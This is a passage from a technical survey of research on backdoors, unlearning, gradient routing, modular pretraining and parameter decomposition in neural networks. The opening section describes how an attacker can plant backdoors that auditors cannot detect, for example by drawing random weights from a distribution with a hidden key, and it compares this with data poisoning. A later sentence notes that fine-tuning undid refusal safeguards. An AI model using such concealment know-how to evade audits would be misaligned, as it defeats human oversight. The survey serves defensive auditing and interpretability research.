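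A stronger result holds even when auditors have the architecture, the weights and all the training data. It applies to models in which the input passes through a layer of random weights and only the part after that layer is trained. The attacker uses the required training algorithm and data but secretly draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. These weights look like ordinary random weights to anyone without the key.

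Like most modern cryptography, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. It covers only particular two-layer networks, not language models. Khilar reports that later researchers extended such results to pretrained image models, and that for one class of deep networks even unlimited computing power would not help the auditor.

In all these constructions, the attacker chooses some of the weights directly or controls the random numbers used to produce them. Someone who can only add bad examples to a training set has less freedom. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that a backdoor installed by poisoning data must rely on a trigger check that the network could learn from examples, and that an auditor with the weights could reconstruct such a check. If that is right, the cryptographic backdoors are a threat mainly from people who publish finished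 models, not from people who poison data. An attacker who controls the training loss has an intermediate amount of freedom, which was enough to defeat the search for the trigger in Khilar's experiments.

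## Removing knowledge: locations found afterwards and locations fixed in training

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge that a language model picked up in ordinary training, such as a person's phone number or how a virus spreads. This is called unlearning, and many unlearning methods first search for the weights that store the knowledge. A researcher who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and can check whether a search method finds it, but nobody can check a search for ordinary knowledge this way. If the search picks the wrong weights, the model may stop giving an answer that it still stores.

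Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues point out in *LACUNA* (2026) that two search methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement doesn't show that either found the right weights. Another test is whether removal works better when it targets the weights a search picked out. According to *LACUNA*, Hwiyeong Lee and others found in 2025 that successful unlearning did not depend on changing the weights that localisation methods had picked out, much as Hase and colleagues had found for editing facts. Either the methods had picked the wrong weights, or unlearning works about equally well in many places. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a model in which they already know where the knowledge is.

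### Putting knowledge in chosen weights

Boglioni and colleagues built such models by choosing the weights before the model saw the information. They invented 1,200 people, each with details such as an email address, a birth city, a phone number and a driver's licence number, and divided them into six groups. They gave each group its own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random across all but the last two layers. They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on general text mixed with text about these people. When an example was about someone in one group, they set the gradients of all other weights to zero so that the example updated only that group's weights, whereas general text updated every weight.

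The models could not memorise the details reliably with 1% or 2% of the weights per group, but they could with 5%. For each kind of detail, the researchers selected 200 people for whom the model could recite that detail. Half came from three groups whose details the model should forget, and half from the three groups it should still remember.

The researchers used the AUROC to measure whether an unlearning method changed the right weights. The AUROC here is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. The score can be, for example, the size of a weight's change or how far the change reversed the weight's training on these people. The researchers tried several scores and reported the best result for each method.

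They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, edits MLPs in early to middle layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which matrices to change. SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely, without searching for a location. For comparison, they gave an "oracle" method the true list of weights, and it changed only those. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The middle columns give the percentage of tokens that the model still got right in answers it should have forgotten and in answers it should have kept.

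| Method | To forget | To keep | AUROC for location |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

Across both models and all four kinds of detail, no existing method scored above 0.516, barely better than guessing. SimNPO removed the answers well without concentrating its changes in the right weights, but it lowered the larger model's scores on a broad knowledge test by 25–31 percentage points. The oracle lowered them by at most 1.5 points.

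The researchers then briefly trained the edited models to answer questions about other people, and asked about each forgotten person 200 times. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses, which suggests that changing the right weights makes removal more durable. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO did as well as the oracle. The two methods also used different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. A cleaner control would apply the oracle's objective to the same number of randomly chosen weights.

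The scores near 0.5 are also weaker evidence against AlphaEdit than they seem. Like ROME, AlphaEdit adds a low-rank matrix, so how much a weight changes depends on its row and column. Each group's weights are scattered at random across rows and columns, so a low-rank change could hardly target only those weights, even if it acted on exactly the right activations. In preliminary tests, the researchers also assigned whole attention heads and neurons to the groups, and the models memorised the details about as well. Such models would give AlphaEdit a fairer test.

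### Gradient routing

LACUNA adapts a technique that researchers developed for a more ambitious purpose, to make unwanted knowledge collect in one part of a network so that they can delete it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, describe the general method. In ordinary training, the network processes an example, and the training algorithm then works backwards from the loss to calculate how each weight should change. Gradient routing blocks some of the gradients on the way back, depending on what the example contains. It replaces an activation $h$ by

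$$m\,h + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(h),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(h)$ has the same value as $h$ but lets no gradient through. The sum always equals $h$, so the network's output doesn't change. If $m = 1$, the weights behind $h$ learn from the example, and if $m = 0$, no gradient reaches them through $h$.

Suppose a model outputs $(a+b)x$, both weights start at zero, and the right output for $x = 1$ is 1. With a squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training raises both $a$ and $b$ by 0.2 in the first step. If a researcher routes the example to $b$, only $b$ rises. After enough steps, $b$ is close to 1 and $a$ is still zero, so deleting $b$ removes everything the model learned from the routed examples.

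Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering, which means deleting the unwanted examples before training, because it can still work when some labels are missing. Both methods require someone to label the examples, and labels for a large training set are never complete. Suppose $b$ has already reached 0.9 when an unlabelled example of the same kind arrives. Both weights can now change, but the remaining error is only 0.1, so $a$ rises by just 0.02, a tenth as much as it would have at the start. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The routed part already predicts related examples well, so those examples cause only small updates in the rest of the network.

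A language model with 303 million parameters showed signs of absorption. During training, whenever the next word was "California", gradients could pass through only one of the numbers in the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although gradients for those words had not been restricted in this way.

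"Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation in Neural Networks" tested removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The aim was to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees. The researchers added extra neurons and routed the training updates from selected words in the labelled forest stories to them. After training, they deleted these neurons and fine-tuned the model briefly on other stories to repair the damage. They then retrained it on 64 forest stories to see how much of its ability to predict such stories returned. When some forest stories had no label, the routed model stayed worse at predicting forest stories than a model trained with the labelled ones filtered out. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method, and gradient routing, after an adjustment for its weaker general performance, was only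 about as robust as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its activations on unwanted text. Gradient routing also made the model worse on the stories it was meant to keep, in proportion to the amount of routed text.

A virology test in a model with 700 million parameters shows how much damage deletion can do. The researchers routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general text. After 32 steps of repair on general text and retraining on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.182 above its original value on virology and 0.032 above it on general text. The typical probability of the next word was therefore about 17% lower on virology and 3% lower on general text. With the 20 routed words left out, the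 gap on virology was still 0.171, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in virology texts.

### Mislabelled data and relearning

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. It reserves one attention head and a few dozen neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. On text labelled "forget", the training algorithm computes all gradients but updates only the reserved weights. On text that is certainly acceptable, it sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its prediction, which trains the rest of the network to predict without them. On unlabelled text, it updates all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

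One experiment removed Spanish from models trained on stories in English and Spanish. Leakage was the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to predict Spanish equally well, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the training data. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the largest model, with 64 million parameters, predicted Spanish after deletion as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from any text the filter misses.

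Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The gradients also supported the absorption hypothesis, because when the researchers turned the masking off, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than in the others. But masking also made the model worse at English than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the fully trained masked model predicted English only about as well as a filtered model did after 80% of its training.

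In a more realistic experiment, researchers tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own topic classifier gave each article one main subject, so articles labelled with other subjects could still contain biology. The researchers compared the masked model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but it needed 5–6% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same general performance.

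They then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology text and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had kept its biology knowledge.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking did about as well as never showing the model the biology articles, and seven times better than unlearning after training. Its small lead over the weak filter may come partly from the masked model's slightly worse general performance. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match that performance, and the two recovery curves converged in the later stages.

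### Removable modules

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the unwanted subject had a few reserved parts of an ordinary network. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each of several subjects its own small MLP, or module, in every layer. The aim was to let a company offer virology to a vaccine laboratory but not to the public without training two models. With a core MLP $E_1$ and modules $E_2, \dots, E_N$, each layer computes

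$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_1$ is always 1 and each other $m_i$ is 1 or 0, depending on whether that module is on. Virology text switches on the virology module and always updates it. General text sometimes switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

Their main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They compared each model with an ordinary one by measuring what fraction of its training the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 on virology, for instance, means that a model predicts virology texts only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

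When all the data was labelled, switching modules off gave results close to those of separately trained, filtered models, both on general text and on the removed subjects. The modular model needed one training run, while filtering needed five. When only half the data was labelled, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for the modular model and 0.85 for filtering, so filtering left considerably more of the unwanted knowledge.

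Training a model on general text alone, then adding a LoRA adapter for each subject, is simpler and worked equally well with complete labels. However, this method's ratio on removed subjects was also 0.85 when half the labels were missing, and performance generally fell when several adapters were on at once. The modules didn't interfere with each other in this way.

Knowledge was less strictly confined here than in LACUNA. In the 800-million-parameter model, half of the specialised batches also updated the core, because not updating the core on any of them would have made the model worse at those subjects. Even so, the low scores after removal suggest that much of the specialised knowledge collected in the modules.

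Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, removal had a larger effect relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and the modular models' results stayed close to those of the filtered models. This is encouraging for larger systems, but the results for 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs. The relearning test was also mild, using about half a million tokens per subject, while the masked Wikipedia model needed 92 million to recover its knowledge of biology. The researchers expect that much more retraining would restore part of the knowledge even in filtered models.

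### Directions that many examples share

With all these methods, researchers decide before training where knowledge should go. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, instead searched trained models for weights that help the model recite memorised text. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights change in a particular direction. In a flat direction, even a fairly large change hardly affects the loss.

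Earlier studies had linked memorisation to high curvature, because a small change to the weights can ruin the model's prediction of a memorised example. Merullo and colleagues averaged curvature over many examples and found that memorisation was linked to low curvature instead. Each memorised text depends on its own directions in the weights, so its effect nearly disappears in the average. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, while another has a curvature of 100 for a single example and 0 for the rest. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.1, so the shared direction's is ten times higher.

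A full calculation of curvature is impossible for a large model, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix $W$, they recorded the activations $a$ entering it and the gradients $g$ at its output over about 20 million tokens, and computed the averages of $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$. The eigenvectors of these two matrices give a set of input directions $v_j$ and output directions $u_i$, which divide the weights into simple pieces:

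$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad \text{curvature of each piece} \approx \lambda_i\,\mu_j.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the average squared activation along $v_j$, and $\lambda_i$ is the average squared gradient along $u_i$. A piece therefore has high curvature if typical inputs activate it strongly and the loss is sensitive to its output.

The researchers kept the pieces with the highest curvature, adding them in order until they reached a chosen share of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. If the $\lambda$ values are 4 and 1 and the $\mu$ values are 3 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The total is 20, so a 60% threshold keeps only the piece with curvature 12.

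They applied this threshold to two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B. The test texts were passages from the training data that the model could continue word for word, and famous historical quotations. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for the passages and from 99.9% to 16.1% for the quotations. BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, reduced recitation to 6.0% for the passages but only to 60.0% for the quotations. The curvature edit didn't use such examples to choose what to remove, which may be why it carried over better to the quotations, a different kind of text. The researchers did need some memorised passages to decide which layers to edit.

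Curvature may not be necessary, though. Deleting the smallest pieces of a singular value decomposition, which uses no data, reduced recitation to 3.0% for the passages and 17.5% for the quotations, with slightly less damage to ordinary text prediction. In the 1-billion-parameter model, curvature had a clearer advantage on the quotations, with recitation at 27.7% against 39.6% for the decomposition.

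An experiment with images provides a better check on what the edit removes. The researchers trained an image classifier after giving 10% of its training images random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the classifier gave 3.5% of these images their memorised label, down from 81.6%, and 66.5% their correct label, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Evidently the network could already recognise most of the mislabelled images, but memorisation had been overriding that ability.

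### What else the flat directions support

In the language model, the same edit affected other abilities to very different degrees.

| Ability | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

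In a word problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model reasoned exactly as before up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. The model might have memorised individual sums, or it might calculate them with a precise mechanism that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which, because both would produce flat directions. The flatness of a direction is evidence that few examples depend on it, but not that it stores a memory.

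The edit reduced recall of rare types of fact more than common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest types, fell by 78%, while accuracy on common types, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. This makes sense if common facts share directions with many other examples. Using the edit to protect privacy would therefore also remove harmless but obscure facts.

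The method can't remove one person's phone number, since it doesn't identify which piece stores what. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that the memories are gone, and they expect that further training could bring memorised text back, as it often does after unlearning.

### Whether a location lasts

Many developers fine-tune a model after localising a behaviour in it. Some methods even use the location to guide the fine-tuning, by freezing everything outside it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested whether circuits stay in place during this process. They fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and judging sentiment, and repeatedly searched for the circuit as training went on. If $I_\theta(e)$ is the effect on the output of patching the connection $e$ when the model has weights $\theta$, the distance between two stages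 is

$$\sum_e \left| I_\theta(e) - I_{\theta'}(e) \right|.$$

If the effects of three connections change from 0.8, 0.1 and 0 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, for instance, the distance is 1.0.

The circuits changed substantially during fine-tuning, even for tasks the model had already mastered. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLPs. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found before fine-tuning is a poor guide to which weights to train, because freezing the other weights may block components the model would have come to use. They also argue that methods that choose weights this way have looked successful mainly because researchers applied them to stored facts, which depend largely on the more stable MLPs.

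Some of the movement may be noise, because circuits can differ considerably between two samples of prompts even when the model is unchanged. In this study, the attention parts were also less consistent across samples than the MLP parts. But Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also found rapid shifts when they tracked weight directions instead of circuits. Such movement could help explain why fine-tuning undid refusal in Llama 2 even when Wei and colleagues froze the weights that supported it.

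It is unclear whether locations fixed in training would last any longer. While a module stays attached, absorption should draw new learning about the module's subject into it. However, Roland and colleagues did not test the effect of later training the model to follow instructions, which they say could strengthen or erode the separation.

Overlap between subjects limits both approaches. According to Boglioni and colleagues, Ting-Yun Chang and others found that attribution methods select largely the same neurons for different memorised texts, so deleting the neurons selected for one text would affect much more than that text. Fixing a location in training can't remove overlap between the subjects themselves. Much of the biology behind a vaccine is also useful for making a weapon, and Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible in such cases.

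The successes with imposed locations don't show that ordinary training stores a fact in a small, separable set of weights. The oracle in LACUNA worked because the researchers had put the information in such a set. For a model that is already trained, the evidence has to come from found locations, and it is much weaker. Existing methods missed the planted weights, deleting flat directions damaged arithmetic along with memorised text, and circuits moved during fine-tuning. Developers training a new model can impose a location, but they have to decide before training what they may later want to remove.

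## A small language model split into weight components

Merullo and colleagues divided weight matrices into simple pieces by curvature, but this did not show what each piece did. Parameter decomposition looks for pieces with separate, recognisable functions. The network should need only a few of them on any given input, and removing any of the others should leave its output unchanged.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports the first full decomposition of a language model with this method. The researchers chose it partly because many other interpretability methods replace part of a model with a different kind of function that imitates it. They argue that this makes it hard to predict how the model will behave on data unlike the data studied, and that an account based on the actual weights should predict this better.

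### Pieces and their importance

The method writes each weight matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each piece reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is what the pieces leave out. A singular value decomposition has a similar form, but its directions are perpendicular, so it can't have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Parameter decomposition allows more pieces because networks seem to carry out more computations than they have neurons.

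Training adjusts the pieces to meet four requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | How training encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the parameters | The pieces add up to the original weights | $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps $\Delta$ small |
| Minimal | As few pieces as possible matter on any input | A penalty on every piece's importance |
| Mechanistically faithful | Any set of pieces that includes the important ones gives the original output | A penalty when ablating unimportant pieces changes the output |
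| Simple | Each piece does as little as possible | Each piece has rank one, and pieces that matter often cost extra |

Mechanistic faithfulness is a strict requirement because pieces count as important even when their effects cancel out. Suppose one piece raises a word's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone shifts it by 3.

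The extra penalty for frequent use favours splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs. If a piece matters on $s$ tokens, the penalty is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$. This value is about 666 for one piece that matters on 100 tokens, but about 567 in total for two pieces that matter on 50 tokens each.

A second network, trained alongside the pieces, estimates which ones matter. It takes the model's activations as input and gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. During training, the researchers multiply each piece by

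$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and the model's output should be the same whatever that strength is.

### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the method. Each component could span the whole network, so 100 components took 100 times as much memory as the network. The method estimated each component's importance from gradients and kept only the highest-scoring components on each input. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons.

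Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, a second version also from 2025, used rank-one pieces, which take much less memory, and replaced the gradients with a trained importance network and random ablations.

Random ablations can miss serious failures. Suppose the output breaks only when ten particular pieces, all with an importance of 0, each fall below a tenth of their full strength. If $r$ is random, this happens on average once in ten billion trials. So the 2026 version also uses an optimiser that adjusts the values of $r$ to damage the output as much as possible. Without this adversarial training, the researchers could find ablations that made the model's predictions worse than random ones.

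The adversarial test also rules out false explanations that are only lookup tables. Such a table would have a separate component for every training text, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. Keeping only the right component would reproduce the output perfectly, but the components would reveal nothing about the model. The table fails the test because the other components must be harmless at any strength.

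However, an unlimited search for damage would be too strict. Suppose 1,000 unused pieces each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a score, at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.3. An optimiser that removed all the negative ones would shift it by about 5, even though no single piece is important. To make this kind of selective removal harder, the researchers test each decomposition with one set of $r$ values for a whole batch of texts.

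### What the pieces reproduce

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large text dataset. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention blocks and MLPs, but not its token vectors or output matrix. The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these mattered at each token.

| Parts of the model kept | Loss on held-out text |
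|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 21%. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training, so the important pieces leave out much of what the model learned after that.

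Adversarial ablation exposes a bigger weakness. The researchers measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces drastically changes the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search, but they expect a better one could withstand much more. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

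Many of the pieces still have recognisable roles, and some span several of the usual units of analysis, such as attention heads. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together direct attention towards recent tokens in several heads. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced this attention, while ablating other query pieces had little effect. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of the mechanism.

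### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a separate network that imitates an MLP. It receives the same activations and reconstructs the MLP's output from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. In a cross-layer transcoder, each entry can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with transcoders or with the important weight pieces. For a given number of active parts, the weight pieces increased the loss less than the transcoders did, under three ways of counting the parts. But the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's output, while the pieces had been trained to preserve the model's final predictions, so the researchers also trained transcoders to preserve the final predictions.

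The results then depended on whether each replacement received activations from the original model or activations containing errors from replacements in earlier layers. The table shows the increase in loss for transcoders that each imitate one layer.

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
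| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders did better than the weight components under the conditions the transcoders were trained for, but failed badly when those conditions changed. The change is a distribution shift inside the network, and the result is some of the best evidence for the researchers' argument about generalisation. However, training with partial ablations had already exposed the weight components to both kinds of disturbance, so their robustness may come from that training as much as from their connection to the real weights. The kind of text also stayed the same throughout.

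The number of weight pieces in use also barely changed when the researchers provided room for eight times as many, whereas transcoders used more entries as their dictionaries grew. The pieces themselves were less stable. In two runs with different random starting points, the average cosine similarity between a piece and its closest match in the other run was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions. The corresponding figure for per-layer transcoders with standard training was 0.81.

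Some of this mismatch may be harmless. If a mechanism needs a rank-two piece of a matrix, that piece can be split into a sum of two rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, researchers can't treat a particular piece as the unique location of a behaviour, even though it consists of real weights.

### How the model chooses "her"

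The model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the weight components behind this prediction. When they removed all but six, the model still predicted "her", and its probability rose to 0.895.

Four of the six components use attention in the last layer to carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost". The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Ablating the last component of the "princess" route in the full model changed the top prediction to "his", so the route matters there too.

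But the six pieces are far from a full explanation. When an optimiser could bring back any of the omitted pieces at any strength, it reduced the probability of "her" to less than 0.0005. The omitted pieces include some that favour other words and some that suppress them. A circuit built to withstand this kind of search needed 150 pieces, and the optimiser could still reduce the probability to 0.443. The faithfulness scores used for circuits in GPT-2 small would not have revealed the problem, because they set everything outside the circuit to one chosen baseline.

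The researchers also tested the six pieces on "The lady lost". With only these pieces, the model still predicted "her". When they instead set the other pieces to random strengths, the probability of "her" was 0.275, compared with 0.969 for the princess sentence. The small circuit therefore also worked on a closely related sentence, but less reliably.

The robust circuit for "The prince lost" had 160 pieces. It shared 95 with the princess circuit but lacked the route for female words. A six-piece circuit found on the prince sentence predicted "his" even when run on the princess sentence. This suggests that the model uses a male pronoun unless something in the sentence indicates a woman, which others could test on new nouns.

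### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece's role is clear, a researcher should be able to change what it does without any training. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. Several pieces in the third layer's MLP are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but show little or no activity on other colons. They edited one of these pieces so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

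They kept the piece's reading direction $v$ and replaced its writing direction $u$. If $e$ is the direction of length 1 that makes the model predict "o", the edited matrix is

$$W' = W - (u + \alpha e)\,v^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because the activation along $v$ is negative on emoticons. If that activation is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, the edited piece adds 6 along $e$.

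The edit made "o" more likely, as intended, but also changed other predictions. For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to produce the same behaviour with few side effects. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the tokens around an emoticon less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

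The hand edit could therefore be useful when there are few labelled examples, but it isn't generally more precise. The researchers say they picked a favourable case, because the model seemed to have a few components that dealt only with emoticons. Many other behaviours are probably less neatly separated.

### Weights that the training text never uses

There is little evidence that weight components help to predict behaviour on unfamiliar data. The sentence about the lady was new but very ordinary, and the emoticon edit was tested on text from the same collection. The two-unit network also gives a theoretical reason for doubt.

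Its output weights are 2 and 10, and the second unit never fires when the inputs are between 0 and 1. Suppose a decomposition of those weights has two pieces:

$$(2,\ 10) = (2,\ c) + (0,\ 10-c).$$

On inputs between 0 and 1, the first piece alone gives the right output for any value of $c$, and the second piece has no effect at any strength. The decomposition therefore meets the requirements equally well with $c$ = 0, 10 or −40. At (1, 6), where the second unit fires, the real network gives 12, but the first piece alone gives 2, 12 or −38 respectively.

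The two pieces still add up to the original weights, so together they still include the 10. Nothing in training a transcoder on the same inputs would lead it to contain the 10. This is an advantage of working with weights, because a researcher can inspect the pieces that seem to do nothing. But the training does not determine what those pieces mean, and the importance network has to extrapolate when given an input like (1, 6). Showing that no input could make such a piece matter would require a bound over all inputs, which researchers have proved for much smaller networks.

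In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) demonstrated the problem by decomposing networks on very little data. They decomposed a toy network with five inputs using only examples in which one input was active. The pieces were correct for that input, but their weights for the other four were arbitrary. They also decomposed a language model's weights using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". The pieces reproduced the model's answers to these prompts, but ablating them had large side effects on ordinary text.

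### Decomposing only the part of interest

Vigouroux and Sharkey's solution, targeted parameter decomposition, uses one stream of text containing the examples they want to explain and another containing a sample of general text. On the chosen examples, the pieces have to reproduce the model's output while an optimiser can remove any amount of the remainder $\Delta$. On general text, $\Delta$ stays at full strength. The importance penalty applies to both streams, so mechanisms that the chosen examples don't use end up in $\Delta$, and training makes the pieces interfere with general text as little as possible.

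They used this to extract the parts of the four-layer model involved in predicting CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. The extraction took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. With only these pieces, the model's predictions on CSS stayed fairly close to the original's, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2. Ablating a piece specific to CSS harmed predictions on CSS but left predictions on other languages unchanged. One such piece responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

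Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a more demanding test on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its token vectors. Using the two import prompts and general text, they found some pieces specific to "numpy" and others specific to "pandas". Ablating the pieces for either library removed its completion, with almost no effect on other text. They then swapped the writing directions within two pairs of these pieces, without changing the reading directions. After the swap, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code.

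The swap is stronger evidence than the emoticon edit that the pieces do what researchers think they do. Training did not reward pieces for working after a swap, and the researchers tried only the two pairs they had chosen in advance. The swap also had little effect on most other text, even where the model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. But short memorised phrases are an easy target, and the method had already used the general text to determine which side effects to avoid. Nothing constrains how the pieces behave on kinds of text missing from both streams.

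The choice of examples also affects the pieces themselves. On the two import prompts, the targeted method found 77 pieces in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition marked 1,708 as important. Two mechanisms that always act together on the chosen examples can merge into one piece, even if they act separately on other inputs.

The method can also miss backup mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce an answer, the importance penalty favours keeping only one, and the other may end up in $\Delta$. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network that had learned to copy a number in two separate ways, and their method missed many of the pieces involved. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS experiment. Using the pieces to remove knowledge could therefore leave a working copy behind.

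### Cost and a sparser alternative

The full decomposition took a lot of compute for such a small model. Going by its published dimensions, the importance network has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Training ran for 400,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens, and each step included a search for harmful ablations. The balance between the penalties and the learning rates also needs a lot of tuning. In a large language model, researchers would have no known mechanisms to check the result against.

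Orgad and colleagues pruned a model with 32 billion parameters, nearly 500 times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that decomposition would have to scale up by several more orders of magnitude to reach the most advanced models. Targeted decomposition requires less computation, but their largest model was only about the size of GPT-2 small.

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to analyse. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, leaving far fewer connections to trace. A zero weight transmits nothing on any input, whereas a piece with zero importance on the text examined may still matter on other text. However, a circuit in a sparse model explains only that model, so developers can't use it to audit an ordinary model they have already trained. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found no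 strong evidence that sparse training makes circuits more stable across rewordings of a prompt.
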